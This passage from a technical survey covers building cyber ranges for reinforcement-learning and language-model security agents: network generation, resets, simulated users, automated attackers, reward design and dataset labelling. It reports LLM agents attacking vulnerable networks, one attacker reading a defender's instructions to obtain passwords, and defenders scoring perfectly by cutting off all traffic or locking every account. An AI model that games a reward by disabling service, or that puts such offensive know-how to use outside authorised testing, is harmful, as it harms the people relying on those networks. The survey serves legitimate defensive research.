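The developers next install the services, pin their versions and fill them with accounts and data. They then add the vulnerabilities. Many take these from Vulhub, a public collection of containers that each run one piece of software with a known flaw. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a flaw that can be exploited on its own may still fail as part of a longer attack.

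Sometimes the first break-in does not give the attacker what the second one needs. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files is no use if the next exploit has to be launched from that machine. In other cases the attacker has the right access but the next exploit still fails, perhaps because the compromised machine lacks a tool it uses or a firewall blocks its connection back to the attacker.

RangeFactory handles both problems in stages. Language-model agents first attack each vulnerable container separately and record what the break-in allows them to do. They succeeded with 239 of 257 containers. A program then combines these flaws into chains of three and discards the combinations that cannot work, which left 1,840 candidate networks out of 23,789 proposals. Finally, an agent uses the recorded exploits to attack each candidate from start to finish, and it succeeded on 1,148 of them (62.4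 per cent).

Building a candidate and making the first attempt took 16.2 minutes on average, or about 26 minutes for each network accepted. The 1,148 networks contain 287 different chains, each in four surroundings of different sizes, so there is less variety than the total suggests. The selection also favours attacks that the testing agent could carry out within an hour. Some rejected networks may have been sound but too hard for it.

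Developers install the monitoring tools before the first attack so they can check that a harmless test event produces an alert. These tools need realistic passwords and access rules. In one CYBER RANGES exercise, the monitoring system still had its default password, which the attacker used to read the company's security logs.

### Deployment scripts and generated networks

Developers script the whole build so that anyone can repeat it. MHBench uses Python and Ansible, a tool that installs and configures software on many machines, to create its networks on the cloud platform OpenStack. Other ranges have their own description languages. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) lists several, including KYPO, CyRIS and VSDL, and points out that in all of them one description produces one network. It proposes a generator that makes many networks from a single specification.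 Singer and colleagues also generated the layouts of 30 of their 40 networks.

Writing network descriptions by hand makes sense for a few networks that must match a particular company. Generating them with software is better when the agent has to cope with networks it has not seen, since writing hundreds of files by hand would be tedious. An ordinary program can vary the number of machines, the subnets and the location of the flaws within set limits. A language model can also turn a plain-language request into a configuration, but it makes more mistakes.

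In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model wrote valid configuration files for NASim, the simulator that NASimEmu extends. They made 25 attempts with each of three methods. About 70 per cent of the files were valid without correction when the model started from a complete working example, compared with 55 per cent with written instructions alone and 40 per cent with an empty template. Typical errors were missing entries and firewall rules that did not match the connections between subnets. Asking the model to correct a faulty file and remember the correction made later files worse, so the researchers kept one fixed example and discarded invalid files.

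At 70 per cent, the model needs fewer than one and a half attempts per valid file, which takes little effort when a program does the checking. A bigger problem is that the checks miss some errors. The paper prints one of the generated networks in full, and it has Microsoft's IIS web server running on a Linux machine. That machine is one of the attacker's two targets, yet the file contains no way to gain full control of a Linux machine. NASim normally requires full control of every target, so no attacker could win under that rule. This may be why the reinforcement-learning attacker failed on that network, although Kampakis and colleagues attribute its failures to rewards that came too rarely.

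Files for real infrastructure are harder to get right because the software must also start. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) asked language models for 153 cloud configurations. Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which are now old models, produced files that deployed at the first attempt in 30.2 and 26.8 per cent of cases, respectively. When the models received the error messages and could try up to 25 times, both reached 98 per cent. *AgentCyTE* (2025) applies the same kind of feedback to cyber ranges because the generated networks often look correct but do not work.

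ScenarioForge limits what the model can get wrong. The model proposes a network, and an ordinary program then replaces each part with something from a catalogue of tested components, or rejects it. After deployment, the program checks the running network:

- every machine exists, and every container is running;
- the expected ports are open;
- permitted connections succeed and forbidden ones fail;
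- the simulated traffic is flowing;
- the planted files and flags are in place.

In a comparison on 50 requests, two language models working through ScenarioForge produced a buildable network every time. A leading model that wrote the files directly succeeded on at most 41, even with detailed guidance and a list of available containers. In a separate test, Acosta and colleagues deployed 226 networks, and all passed the checks.

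This perfect score is hard to compare with RangeFactory's 62.4 per cent because Acosta and colleagues had tested the components beforehand, and their automatic checks do not exploit the vulnerable services. More than half of the 867 steps in their networks rely on such a service, so a network can pass with every service running and still contain an attack that fails. RangeFactory's full attack is meant to catch this kind of failure.

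### Snapshots and resets

Each episode has to start from the same state. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) describes the cleanest method, which is to create new virtual machines for every run. Scripts install the system, add exactly one vulnerability and create an ordinary account and an administrator's account. Rebuilding is slow, though, and if the scripts download software from the internet, a machine built next month may differ from one built today. Keeping local copies of all the packages prevents such differences.

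Restoring a snapshot is faster. If the snapshot covers only the disk, every service still has to start up again. A snapshot that includes memory restores the services already running, but the developers have to capture all the machines at the same moment, or some will have open connections that others have no record of. The developers also have to correct the clocks, because Windows domains by default refuse logins from machines whose clocks are more than five minutes out.

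A reboot clears programs in memory and often the firewall rules, but it leaves changed passwords and planted files on the disk. A full reset has to undo those changes and also cover the routers, the monitoring database and the machines from which the agents work. Old logs are easy to forget, and they can contain passwords that an agent discovered or changed in an earlier episode. One way to test the reset is to run a fixed attack, reset the network and run the same attack again. If the second run goes differently, something probably survived the reset.

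### Simulating ordinary users

The number of simulated users affects when a defender should interrupt a service. Suppose the defender loses 100 points if the intruder copies the database and one point for each user it disconnects. With 20 users on the web server, the defender loses 20 points by isolating it, so it should do so only if the chance of losing the database is above 20 per cent. With no users, there is no penalty for isolation, and the best policy is to isolate the server at the first step of every episode. A fixed penalty for isolation makes the defender more cautious, but it doesn't change with the number of users logged in.

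Some attacks also depend on users' actions. In one CYBER RANGES exercise, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, which could not work because there were no users to open them.

The simplest simulated user is a script with a timetable. It logs in at nine, opens a few web pages, saves a file and logs out at five. Hürten and colleagues add randomness to such scripts with a tool called Droids. Its basic jobs each perform one action, such as fetching a page or copying a file, and other jobs run these in sequence, in parallel or at random intervals. A text file for each type of user sets how active that user is and how they divide their time between the web and the file server.

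Droids was inspired by GHOSTS, an open-source tool from Carnegie Mellon University that operates real applications, so that browsers and mail programs leave their usual traces. A central server directs the simulated people on all the machines. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) uses GHOSTS in a copy of an industrial network. The developers first defined each simulated person's job, knowledge, schedule and contacts. They created five roles: an ordinary user and a victim of the attack on the office staff, the same two roles on the plant staff, and a member of the engineering department. The simulated colleagues also email each other.

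Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*, control each workstation with an external program that combines fixed rules with deep learning. Other models write believable conversations and documents for the simulated staff. Because the controlling program runs outside the workstation, an intruder who searches the machine is less likely to find signs that its user is artificial.

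If the developers have logs from a real company, they can fit the timetable to them. The simplest approach is to count how often people do something at each hour of the day. If $u$ users performed an action $n_h$ times during hour $h$ over $d$ days, the hourly rate per user is

$$\lambda_h = \frac{n_h}{u\,d},$$

and the chance that a simulated user performs the action at least once in a step of $\Delta$ hours is $1 - e^{-\lambda_h \Delta}$. Suppose 50 users opened 3,000 files between nine and ten o'clock over 20 working days. That is three files per user per hour, or a chance of about 0.4 per cent in a five-second step. Three workstations would then open roughly one file between them in an eight-minute episode.

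Realistic users may therefore do very little in a short episode. Developers can speed them up, but this also raises the rate of false alarms. The formula also treats every action as independent, while real people work in bursts and open the same files as their colleagues. Developers can produce more natural sequences by counting which action usually follows which. Hicks and colleagues recommend using real logs to check the simulated users as well as to create them. Such care seems rare. *PHASE* (2025) cites a survey in which only about 8 per cent of cyber ranges made realistic traffic a priority.

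### Automating the attacker

A fixed script is the easiest attacker to build. The one in Hürten and colleagues' range starts on a compromised workstation, explores the network and exploits a flaw in an internal web server. It then copies passwords and configuration files, sends them out through the workstation and deletes its traces. Because a script does almost the same thing every time, developers can tell whether a strange result comes from the network or from the defender. But a defender can memorize the script. Hicks and colleagues recommend fixed attackers for early versions and debugging, then attackers that vary, switch strategies or learn alongside the defender.

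Caldera, from the non-profit organization MITRE, is more flexible. It draws on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. Caldera's actions, like those in Atomic Red Team, come with ready-made commands, and some require facts such as a password or another machine's address. A small program on each compromised machine runs the commands and sends back new facts, which make further actions possible. A separate component, the planner, chooses the next action.

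An attacker's success depends more on which actions it chooses than on how many it has. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, which has a library of over 1,000 actions, on ten MHBench networks, and it made little progress with any of the built-in strategies they tried. But Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to choose actions, and those agents used Caldera to take over a nine-machine network.

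A classical planner works out the whole attack in advance. It takes a list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that leads from the entry point to the target. On the eight-machine network, it would find the route from the public web server through the time server to the database. The plan is easy to check, and the planner can find alternative routes if the developers close one. But it needs a correct description of the network, which a real intruder would not have, and it has to plan again whenever an action fails unexpectedly.

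Language-model attackers explore the network during the attack. In the tests by Singer and colleagues, the best earlier system, which let the model type commands directly, obtained valuable data in only 3 of the 40 networks. In a closer analysis of ten of the networks, the commands completed 1 to 30 per cent of the necessary tasks. The models pursued irrelevant leads, made mistakes in their commands and lost track of what they had found.

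Incalmo instead has the language model choose a task, such as scanning a subnet or infecting a server, and a specialized program carries it out with standard tools. Another program records the machines and passwords found so far. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Success meant obtaining at least one valuable machine or piece of data, not necessarily taking over the whole network.

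That comparison used 2025 models, and newer models do better without such help. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 ordinary hacking tools, and it captured every flag on four of the eight MHBench networks they tried. Although its instructions called for stealth, it set off obvious alerts by frequently scanning ports and trying passwords, so a defender that catches such an attacker may still miss a careful human.

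Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost up to $15 each. A hundred test episodes are affordable at that price, but the 40,000 episodes in one of Le and Stadler's training runs could cost up to $600,000. For now, scripts and planners are better suited to training reinforcement-learning defenders, and language-model attackers are better suited to testing them.

### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

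In most ranges, the network changes only when the participant does something. In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues proposed Dynamic Cyber Ranges, in which language-model defenders change the network during an attack. The defenders can block addresses, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys. The aim is to keep ranges difficult as attackers improve.

On two MHBench networks, the researchers tried a defender on a single machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with full access to the network. Each session lasted an hour. In the two CYBER RANGES exercises, the defender had administrators' passwords and a plan of the network, and started 30 minutes before the attacker. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that companies can run on their own hardware.

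| Network | Defender | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | On one web server | 4 of 6 flags |
| | On every machine, or central | 0 of 6 flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | On one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| | On every machine, or central | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company exercise | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12 h 9 min |
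| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Two-organization exercise | None | 16 machines in about 48 h |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min |
| | alias2-mini | 0 machines in 4 h 39 min |

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0 to 55 per cent. This range leaves out the defenders' weaker results in the table, including one where the attacker captured four flags out of six and another where alias2-mini made no difference. The introduction also gives a capture rate of 100 per cent for the undefended 30-machine network, but the attacker captured 20 of its 30 flags.

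The defenders got their best results on the 30-machine network by setting the firewalls to drop all traffic. This made every server unreachable, which stopped the attacker but would also have cut off the company's staff. It counted as a perfect defence because the experiment had no simulated users and the score did not include availability. A penalty for lost service would show whether the defenders could stop the attacker and keep the network running.

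The results of the exercises are also less clear than they look. In the two-organization exercise, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over 16 machines. Its first undefended session is a fairer comparison with the defended ones, and in that session it took over three machines in just over four hours. The researchers attribute alias2-mini's success in this exercise mainly to strong passwords and login limits that were already in place, because the model had mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own machine.

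In the company exercise, the attacker took over six machines when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending, the same number as in an earlier undefended session in which workstations crashed. The time taken is better evidence that the defender helped, because the attacker needed about three times as long as in its best undefended session. The attacker eventually got through because the defender had changed the staff passwords but not the monitoring system's default password. It logged in to that system and found a new administrator's password in the records of the defender's commands.

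In one early run, the attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords. The researchers then gave each agent its own machine. Their broader claim that such ranges will stay difficult as models improve is untested, because they used only one attacking model against the defenders and ran most combinations once.

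### Common faults

Many strange results come from the environment rather than the agent. The table lists common faults and ways to check for them.

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| State left over after a reset | Scores drift from one episode to the next; old passwords still work | Compare files, accounts, firewall rules and logs with the original state |
| Services not yet settled | The first commands fail but work a minute later | Start only after a test login and a database query succeed |
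| Attack tools that work only on the authors' image | An exploit works alone but fails from a compromised machine | Run the whole attack from the positions where the agent will be |
| Identical machines | Flags fall in groups; guarding one machine changes nothing | Vary passwords and software; count the different steps needed |
| Programs that expect the internet | One type of traffic swamps the rest | Break down the traffic by type before recording |
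| Lost connections and crashes | Runs end early with scores near zero | Log technical failures separately and repeat the runs |

The 30-machine network shows how much identical machines can distort a score. It has ten web servers with the same flaw and ten staff machines with the same default password. An attacker that solves one of each can repeat the steps on the rest, so capturing 20 flags shows only a handful of skills. A defender on one web server had little effect because the attacker could use the same flaw on the other nine.

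Software that relies on internet access caused a problem in one of Hürten and colleagues' recordings. Browsers repeatedly tried to send usage data to an outside service but could not find it. The failed look-ups accounted for about 216,000 of the 238,000 connections, and the share of traffic using UDP rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

Technical failures can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a commercial practice network with 27 flags. Eight runs ended early with at most one flag captured, because the connection dropped or a tool stopped responding. The best run captured eight flags.

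## Defining what the agent sees, does and is rewarded for

An emulated network produces packets, logs and running processes, none of which a learning algorithm can use directly. Developers have to decide which readings reach the agent, what it can do and when, and what reward follows. Hicks and colleagues separate mistakes in these decisions from mistakes in copying the network. Their "virtualisation gap" is the difference between the copied network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. Their "modelling gap" arises when that network is poorly translated into a learning task. An agent trained on the live network would have no virtualisation gap, but it could still have a modelling gap, for example if its reward did not account for the users it disconnected.

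Modelling mistakes are common. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security problems, from malware detection to network defence. In 39, the description left part of the learning task unclear. In 23, the task violated the Markov assumption or misrepresented the security problem, though six of these had only minor errors. As an example of a misrepresented problem, the review describes a defender that earns high rewards by locking every account.

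### Observations from real monitoring tools

The easiest way to build an observation is to read the simulator's variables, including whether each machine is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call this a "magic" observation because no real tool can supply it. The simulator Yawning Titan gives its defender this information.

An agent trained this way learns to restore a machine whenever its "compromised" value is 1. On a real network, the developers have to set that value from something else, most likely an alert. In the first section's example, a healthy machine raised an alert in 5 per cent of steps. If all eight machines raised alerts at that rate, the agent would restore healthy machines about 40 times in a 100-step episode, or once every 12 seconds. It would not have learned to wait for a second alert or examine the machine first, because neither was useful in training.

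A realistic observation is built from the output of monitoring tools. For each machine, a program can count the alerts that arrived during the last step, check whether the services respond, and record the agent's previous action and its result. Alerts that reach a real analyst two minutes late should reach the agent late too. Cyberwheel's simulated detectors follow this approach. During training, the program that calculates rewards and scores can still read the network's true state, as long as the agent cannot.

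Observations can also contain too little information. CAGE-2 describes each machine with four bits, for a total of 52 bits. A human analyst would also see which program set off an alert and which address it contacted, and could use this to distinguish a health check from a port scan.

Each number also has to keep its meaning when the agent moves to another environment. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attacking agents in one simulator and ran them in others. In NetSecGame, an agent won 13.5 per cent of episodes when the researchers matched the old and new observations only by position, and 47.4 per cent when they rewrote the observations and actions in terms of the stage of the attack on each machine. In CyberBattleSim, the agent won no episodes even with this rewriting. It chose to do nothing at every step because the same positions in the list had different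 meanings there. After the researchers added a neural network that aligned the two sets of observations, it won all 20 test episodes. Differences between the log formats of real tools can cause the same problem.

### Networks that change size

Most defenders read a list of numbers that gets longer when a machine is added to the network. Sandoval and colleagues also note this problem in the highest-scoring CAGE entries. Developers can reserve empty places for new machines, but the order still matters because each position belongs to a particular machine. If someone removes a web server and the later machines move up one place, the agent may read the time server's alerts as the database's.

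A graph avoids both problems. Each machine is a node with its own numbers, and lines between nodes represent connections. A graph neural network updates the description $h_i$ of every machine with the same formula, such as

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\Big).$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of machines connected to machine $i$, training sets the values in $W_1$ and $W_2$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The sizes of $W_1$ and $W_2$ do not depend on the number of machines, so the same trained model can process 8 machines or 80. After a few rounds, each machine's description also reflects the machines near it, and the agent can score "isolate" or "restore" for each machine separately.

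CAGE 4, in which five defenders share a company network, is a good test of whether an agent can handle networks of different sizes, because the number of machines in each security zone is random. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) uses graph layers to compress each part of the network into a fixed-length summary, so copies of a single trained agent can defend parts with different sizes and layouts.

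Graphs need an up-to-date map of the network's connections, which not every company has. The formula also treats two machines alike if they have the same numbers and similar neighbours, so the numbers must include each machine's role, such as holding customer data. An agent that can read a new network may still defend it badly. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* cites experiments in which agents trained on CAGE-2 struggled when the network layout or the attacker changed.

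### Actions that exist on a real network

Each action should correspond to something a defender can do on the real network. The table gives possible counterparts for four common actions.

| Action | Counterpart on a real network | Result to report to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | A firewall rule that blocks its traffic | Whether the rule is active |
| Remove an intruder | A command that stops a process and deletes its files | Whether the process has returned |
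| Restore a machine | A rebuild from a stored disk image | In progress, finished or failed |
| Place a decoy | A fake service on spare hardware | Whether it is running, and later any connections to it |

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) matches the CAGE 4 actions to commands in OpenC2, a standard language for controlling security tools. This is a useful start, but a command such as "investigate" does not specify which logs to collect. Hicks and colleagues warn that such broad actions can hide decisions the defender needs to make, while very detailed actions make the list so long that learning slows. They suggest choosing a level of detail that suits the intended operator's role.

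Some actions are impossible at a given moment, such as restoring a machine that is already being rebuilt. Masking removes them from the agent's choices. If the neural network gives action $a$ the score $z_a$, the masked policy chooses it with probability

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{m_a e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b e^{z_b}},$$

where $m_a$ is 1 if the action is possible and 0 if it is not. The agent then wastes no training time on impossible choices. The mask must use only information that a real defender would have. If "remove" were available only on machines the intruder controls, the list of available actions would reveal where the intruder is.

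An action that might fail should stay available to the agent. For example, a real restoration can fail because the backup is damaged, and the agent can learn to handle this only if restorations sometimes fail in training and the observation includes the result.

### Turns, delays and episode length

On a real network, attackers, users and defenders act at the same time. Most environments divide time into equal steps and give each side one turn per step. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, measured the effect of turn order in Yawning Titan, on chains of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker struck in 90 per cent of steps and never failed. When it moved first, a good defender could restore the machine before the step ended. A reward calculated at the end of the step would then treat the network as clean, even though a real intruder might have had time to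 copy files. The researchers therefore scored each step by

$$\text{Score}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}}, m_t^{\text{end}}),$$

the larger of the numbers of compromised machines during the step and at its end. With the attacker moving first, the best possible average is 0.9.

The researchers also varied the order of moves, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. With the most successful reward, defenders averaged 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first and 4.50 when the order varied. Each defender was trained and tested under the same order, so the result shows that irregular timing makes the task harder. It doesn't show how a defender trained on regular turns would cope with irregular ones. Hicks and colleagues recommend avoiding turns where possible. They cite R3ACE, a simulator that processes events in continuous time but has so far done so only on a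 very small problem.

Defensive actions also take time. In CAGE 4, restoring a machine takes five steps, removing an intruder three and placing a decoy two. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that the simulator silently ignores any order sent to a busy defender. It still deducts one point for an ignored restoration, and the standard observation does not include whether the defender is busy.

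Two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, avoid the problem because their developers added a check. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its average score fell from −136 to −282, even though it carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 test episodes. Castro and colleagues' language-model defender had no such check. In one episode, 101 of its 499 recorded decisions were in a group where it typically ordered an analysis while still setting up a decoy.

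The way an environment treats busy steps also affects learning. KEEP skips those steps in training and adds their rewards to the next decision. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of agents from scratch, one of each pair with the check and one without. The agents without it were ahead in all four pairs after 100 rounds of training and behind in all four from 200 rounds on. Four pairs are few, and the experiment does not identify the cause. KEEP also discounts future rewards once per decision, however long the action takes. An action that lasts $d$ steps should discount everything after it by $\gamma^d$:

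$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^d G_{t+d}$$

With the same discount factor $\gamma$, an agent looks less far ahead when its steps are shorter. A loss 50 minutes away with 30-second steps counts as much as one about eight minutes away with five-second steps, because both are 100 steps away. Developers who shorten the steps from 30 seconds to five would have to raise $\gamma$ from 0.99 to $0.99^{1/6}$, or about 0.9983, to keep the same discount per minute.

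Episodes impose a stricter limit, because nothing after the last step affects the reward. A defender trained in eight-minute episodes is not rewarded for preparing for an intruder who waits an hour, and Hicks and colleagues note that some real intruders wait months or years. They recommend an open-ended task for such threats, although fixed episodes make training and evaluation simpler.

### When restoring a machine pays

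As an example of typical reward values, Hicks and colleagues give −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for doing nothing. Suppose that the penalty of 2 applies at every step, that an ignored breach would last $L$ steps and that restoring the machine ends it immediately. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine is compromised, given the alert. Restoring is worth −1, and waiting is worth $0.1 - 2Lp$ on average. The bonus counts only once because the defender does nothing in the later steps either way. Restoring therefore pays when

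$$-1 > 0.1 - 2Lp, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{0.55}{L}.$$

If restoring takes five steps and the intruder keeps control until it finishes, $L - 5$ replaces $L$.

| Steps the breach would last | Restore if $p$ is above (immediate effect) | Restore if $p$ is above (five-step delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | Never |
| 4 | 14% | Never |
| 10 | 5.5% | 11% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 3.7% |

The alert in the first section meant a 17 per cent chance of a breach. If the breach would last five minutes, the defender should ignore the alert when steps are five minutes long, because the breach lasts only one step, but restore the machine when steps are 30 seconds long, because the same breach lasts ten. To keep the policy the same, developers can set the penalty per minute rather than per step. A penalty of 0.4 points per minute comes to 2 points per five-minute step and 0.2 per 30-second step, and the threshold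 for restoring the machine is 55 per cent in both cases.

The policy also changes near the end of an episode. With three steps left, a breach can lead to at most three steps of penalties, so the threshold rises to 18 per cent. An agent that can tell how much time is left will learn to ignore a late alert that it would have acted on earlier.

These effects are easy to miss when the reward is poorly documented. According to Castro and colleagues, defenders in CAGE 4 lose points when users cannot work, even when the defenders' own actions are the cause. The simulator also deducts one point for every restoration, a penalty that Rice and colleagues did not find in the published reward tables. This penalty accounts for 41 per cent of KEEP's total loss and for 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL leads KEEP, so most of that lead comes from ordering fewer restorations.

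### What two CAGE-2 defenders learned

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined how two high-scoring CAGE-2 defenders behaved. They ran the winner, Cardiffuni, and the third-placed defender, Mindrake, for 9,000 episodes each and recorded the true state of every machine before and after each action.

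Mindrake and Cardiffuni had similar scores but acted differently. Mindrake mostly placed decoys. About 56 per cent of Cardiffuni's actions were "remove", which clears an intruder with ordinary user access but not one with full control. Only 0.26 per cent of its actions were removals on a machine where the intruder had user access, so roughly one removal in 200 could have worked. CAGE-2 has no penalty for a pointless removal, so the reward did not discourage them. On a real network, repeatedly stopping processes could disrupt users.

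Both defenders also restored machines more often than necessary. In 65 to 70 per cent of cases, the intruder had only user access, and removing it would have worked without the one-point penalty for restoring. The defenders may have restored as a precaution, because one successful exploit in four or five gave the attacker full control immediately. If a failed removal leads to one more turn with a breached server and then a restoration, for a loss of two points, trying removal first would lose 0.4 to 0.5 points on average, compared with one point for restoring immediately. Restoring first makes sense only if the extra turn would let the attacker do another two or three points of damage, which is possible because disrupting the main operational server carries a ten-point penalty.

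The defenders usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps, and their decoys blocked up to 94 per cent of the exploits that would have given the attacker full control. But 40 to 45 per cent of the attackers' attempts to gain full control were on machines they already fully controlled, and after a failed exploit they tended to try the same one again. The decoys were also less realistic because CAGE-2 puts them on production machines, while companies usually run them on separate hardware.

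### The case for sparse rewards

A dense reward assigns values to many states and actions, while a sparse reward assigns them to only a few outcomes. Hicks and colleagues prefer sparse rewards where they are practical, because every value in a dense reward sets a trade-off against the others that the agent can exploit. In their example, one step with a compromised machine carries the same penalty as two restorations, whether the machine is a receptionist's laptop or the main database.

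Bates and colleagues compared five rewards in Yawning Titan, with 25 training runs for each network size and turn order. These are the average numbers of compromised machines when the defender could use decoys:

| Reward at each step | Compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 |
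| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 |

The last reward is also sparse, but it did worst. As the defender improves, it loses all the machines less often, so it receives less information to learn from.

The advantage was smaller in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE-2. Agents trained with a sparse positive reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines, against 1.41 with the standard reward. Attackers gained full control of machines in the enterprise subnet 1.3 times per episode instead of 21.8. The agents also restored machines less often, although nothing in their reward discouraged it. But attackers disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03, so the standard reward would be better for a company that mainly needs to keep that server running. The worst 5 per cent of cases also averaged 3.11 compromised machines instead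 of 2.02. The paper's general claim that sparse rewards produce lower-risk defenders therefore holds much better in Yawning Titan than in MiniCAGE.

The usual objection to sparse rewards is that they slow learning, because the agent may act for a long time before it receives one. In *Less is more?*, an earlier study in Yawning Titan, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) found a case where this happens. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, a step could end with a clean network only if the attacker skipped its turn, which it did 10 per cent of the time. On 50 machines, agents with the sparse positive reward averaged 12.7 compromised machines, and agents with a dense reward 8.3. With decoys, the defender could prevent attacks and earn the reward often, and the averages were 1.4 with the sparse reward and 8.4 with the dense one. In a five-machine test where the attacker moved first,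 the sparse reward led to faster learning.

Other features of both studies also made sparse rewards easier to learn from. In Yawning Titan, episodes started with a clean network or close to it, so the agent could earn the reward early, and the defender saw directly which machines were compromised. An agent that receives only noisy alerts would have more trouble learning which action earned the reward, so it would probably need more training.

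Hicks and colleagues suggest training on small networks first and enlarging them gradually. Another remedy is to add hints that leave the best policy unchanged. Developers choose a function $\Phi$ that rates each state, for example minus one for each compromised machine, and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward when the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. The agent loses about a point when the intruder takes a machine and gets about a point back when it clears the machine. It cannot profit by letting the intruder in and removing it again. The ordinary penalty of one point per compromised machine per step does not have this form, so it can change which policy is best. According to Bates and colleagues, it is still unclear whether such a function can work for a defender that sees only part of the network's state.

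## Preparing recorded traffic, logs and alerts as training data

Many of the alerts in a defender's observations come from detectors that developers trained on recorded traffic and logs. Developers can also fit simulated users and attackers to recordings, as with the hourly activity rates described earlier. In offline reinforcement learning, they try to learn a defence policy directly from logs, with no environment for the agent to practise in.

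The data required depends on what is being trained. A detector needs correctly labeled examples of attacks. *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors* (2025), for example, uses three public datasets to train programs that estimate which stage an attack has reached. A model of ordinary users needs several weeks of normal work and no attacks. Offline reinforcement learning needs a record of what the defender did and what happened next, which most intrusion datasets lack.

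### Recording and labelling an attack

A cyber range is the easiest network to record, because the developers control the attacker and can have it log everything it does. On the eight-machine network, the attacking script would log when each command started and ended, which machine and process ran it, what it targeted and whether it worked, while the range recorded packets, system logs and alerts. A program would then compare the two records and label an event as an attack if it belonged to a process or connection that the attacker started, and as normal otherwise. The administrator's health check would count as normal even if it ran during the attack.

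The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity used a cruder method for CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets. It recorded five days of traffic on a test network and summarized it as 2.8 million flows, each a row of statistics about one connection, such as its duration and packet sizes. The institute labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the attack, regardless of its contents.

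Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that many of these flows contained no attack. In one password-guessing attack on a website, the attacker sent data in only 151 of 1,365 flows. Infected machines tried to contact the computer that controlled them, and it rejected two out of three attempts, but the dataset still labelled the failed attempts as botnet traffic. The researchers relabelled such flows as "attempted". Their table lists 447,362 attempted flows, which must be a mistake. The number of normal flows fell by exactly that amount at an earlier stage of the corrections, and the attack categories lost only about 9,100 flows to the new label.

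The institute's software, CICFlowMeter, had also divided the traffic into flows incorrectly. A TCP connection normally ends after both sides have sent a FIN packet, which signals that the sender has no more data to send, but the software closed the flow at the first FIN. The last few packets then became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9 per cent of the dataset.

Such mistakes may not show in the overall score. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original and the corrected data. They measured its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks it finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). The average was 0.99 both times, but the score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. On the original data, the classifier had learned to recognize failed connections rather than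 botnet commands. Scores on the two versions are not quite comparable, because the corrected one counts attempted attacks as normal.

Labels taken from the attacker's log are accurate only if the machines' clocks agree. If the attacker's clock is three seconds ahead and the blue agent acts in five-second steps, about 60 per cent of the attacker's actions will fall in the wrong step. One remedy is to send every machine a request containing a unique string at the start and end of the recording, find that string in each log and correct the times. Exact attack times also matter. Engelen and colleagues had to adjust the published times before they could reproduce the labels in CICIDS2017.

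The developers next remove fields that reveal the label. These include obvious ones, such as the attack's start time, and ones that look like ordinary data, such as the attacker's address, the date and the name of the recording file. The agent still needs data identifying the machine an alert concerns, but the detector should not use the machine's name as evidence of an attack.

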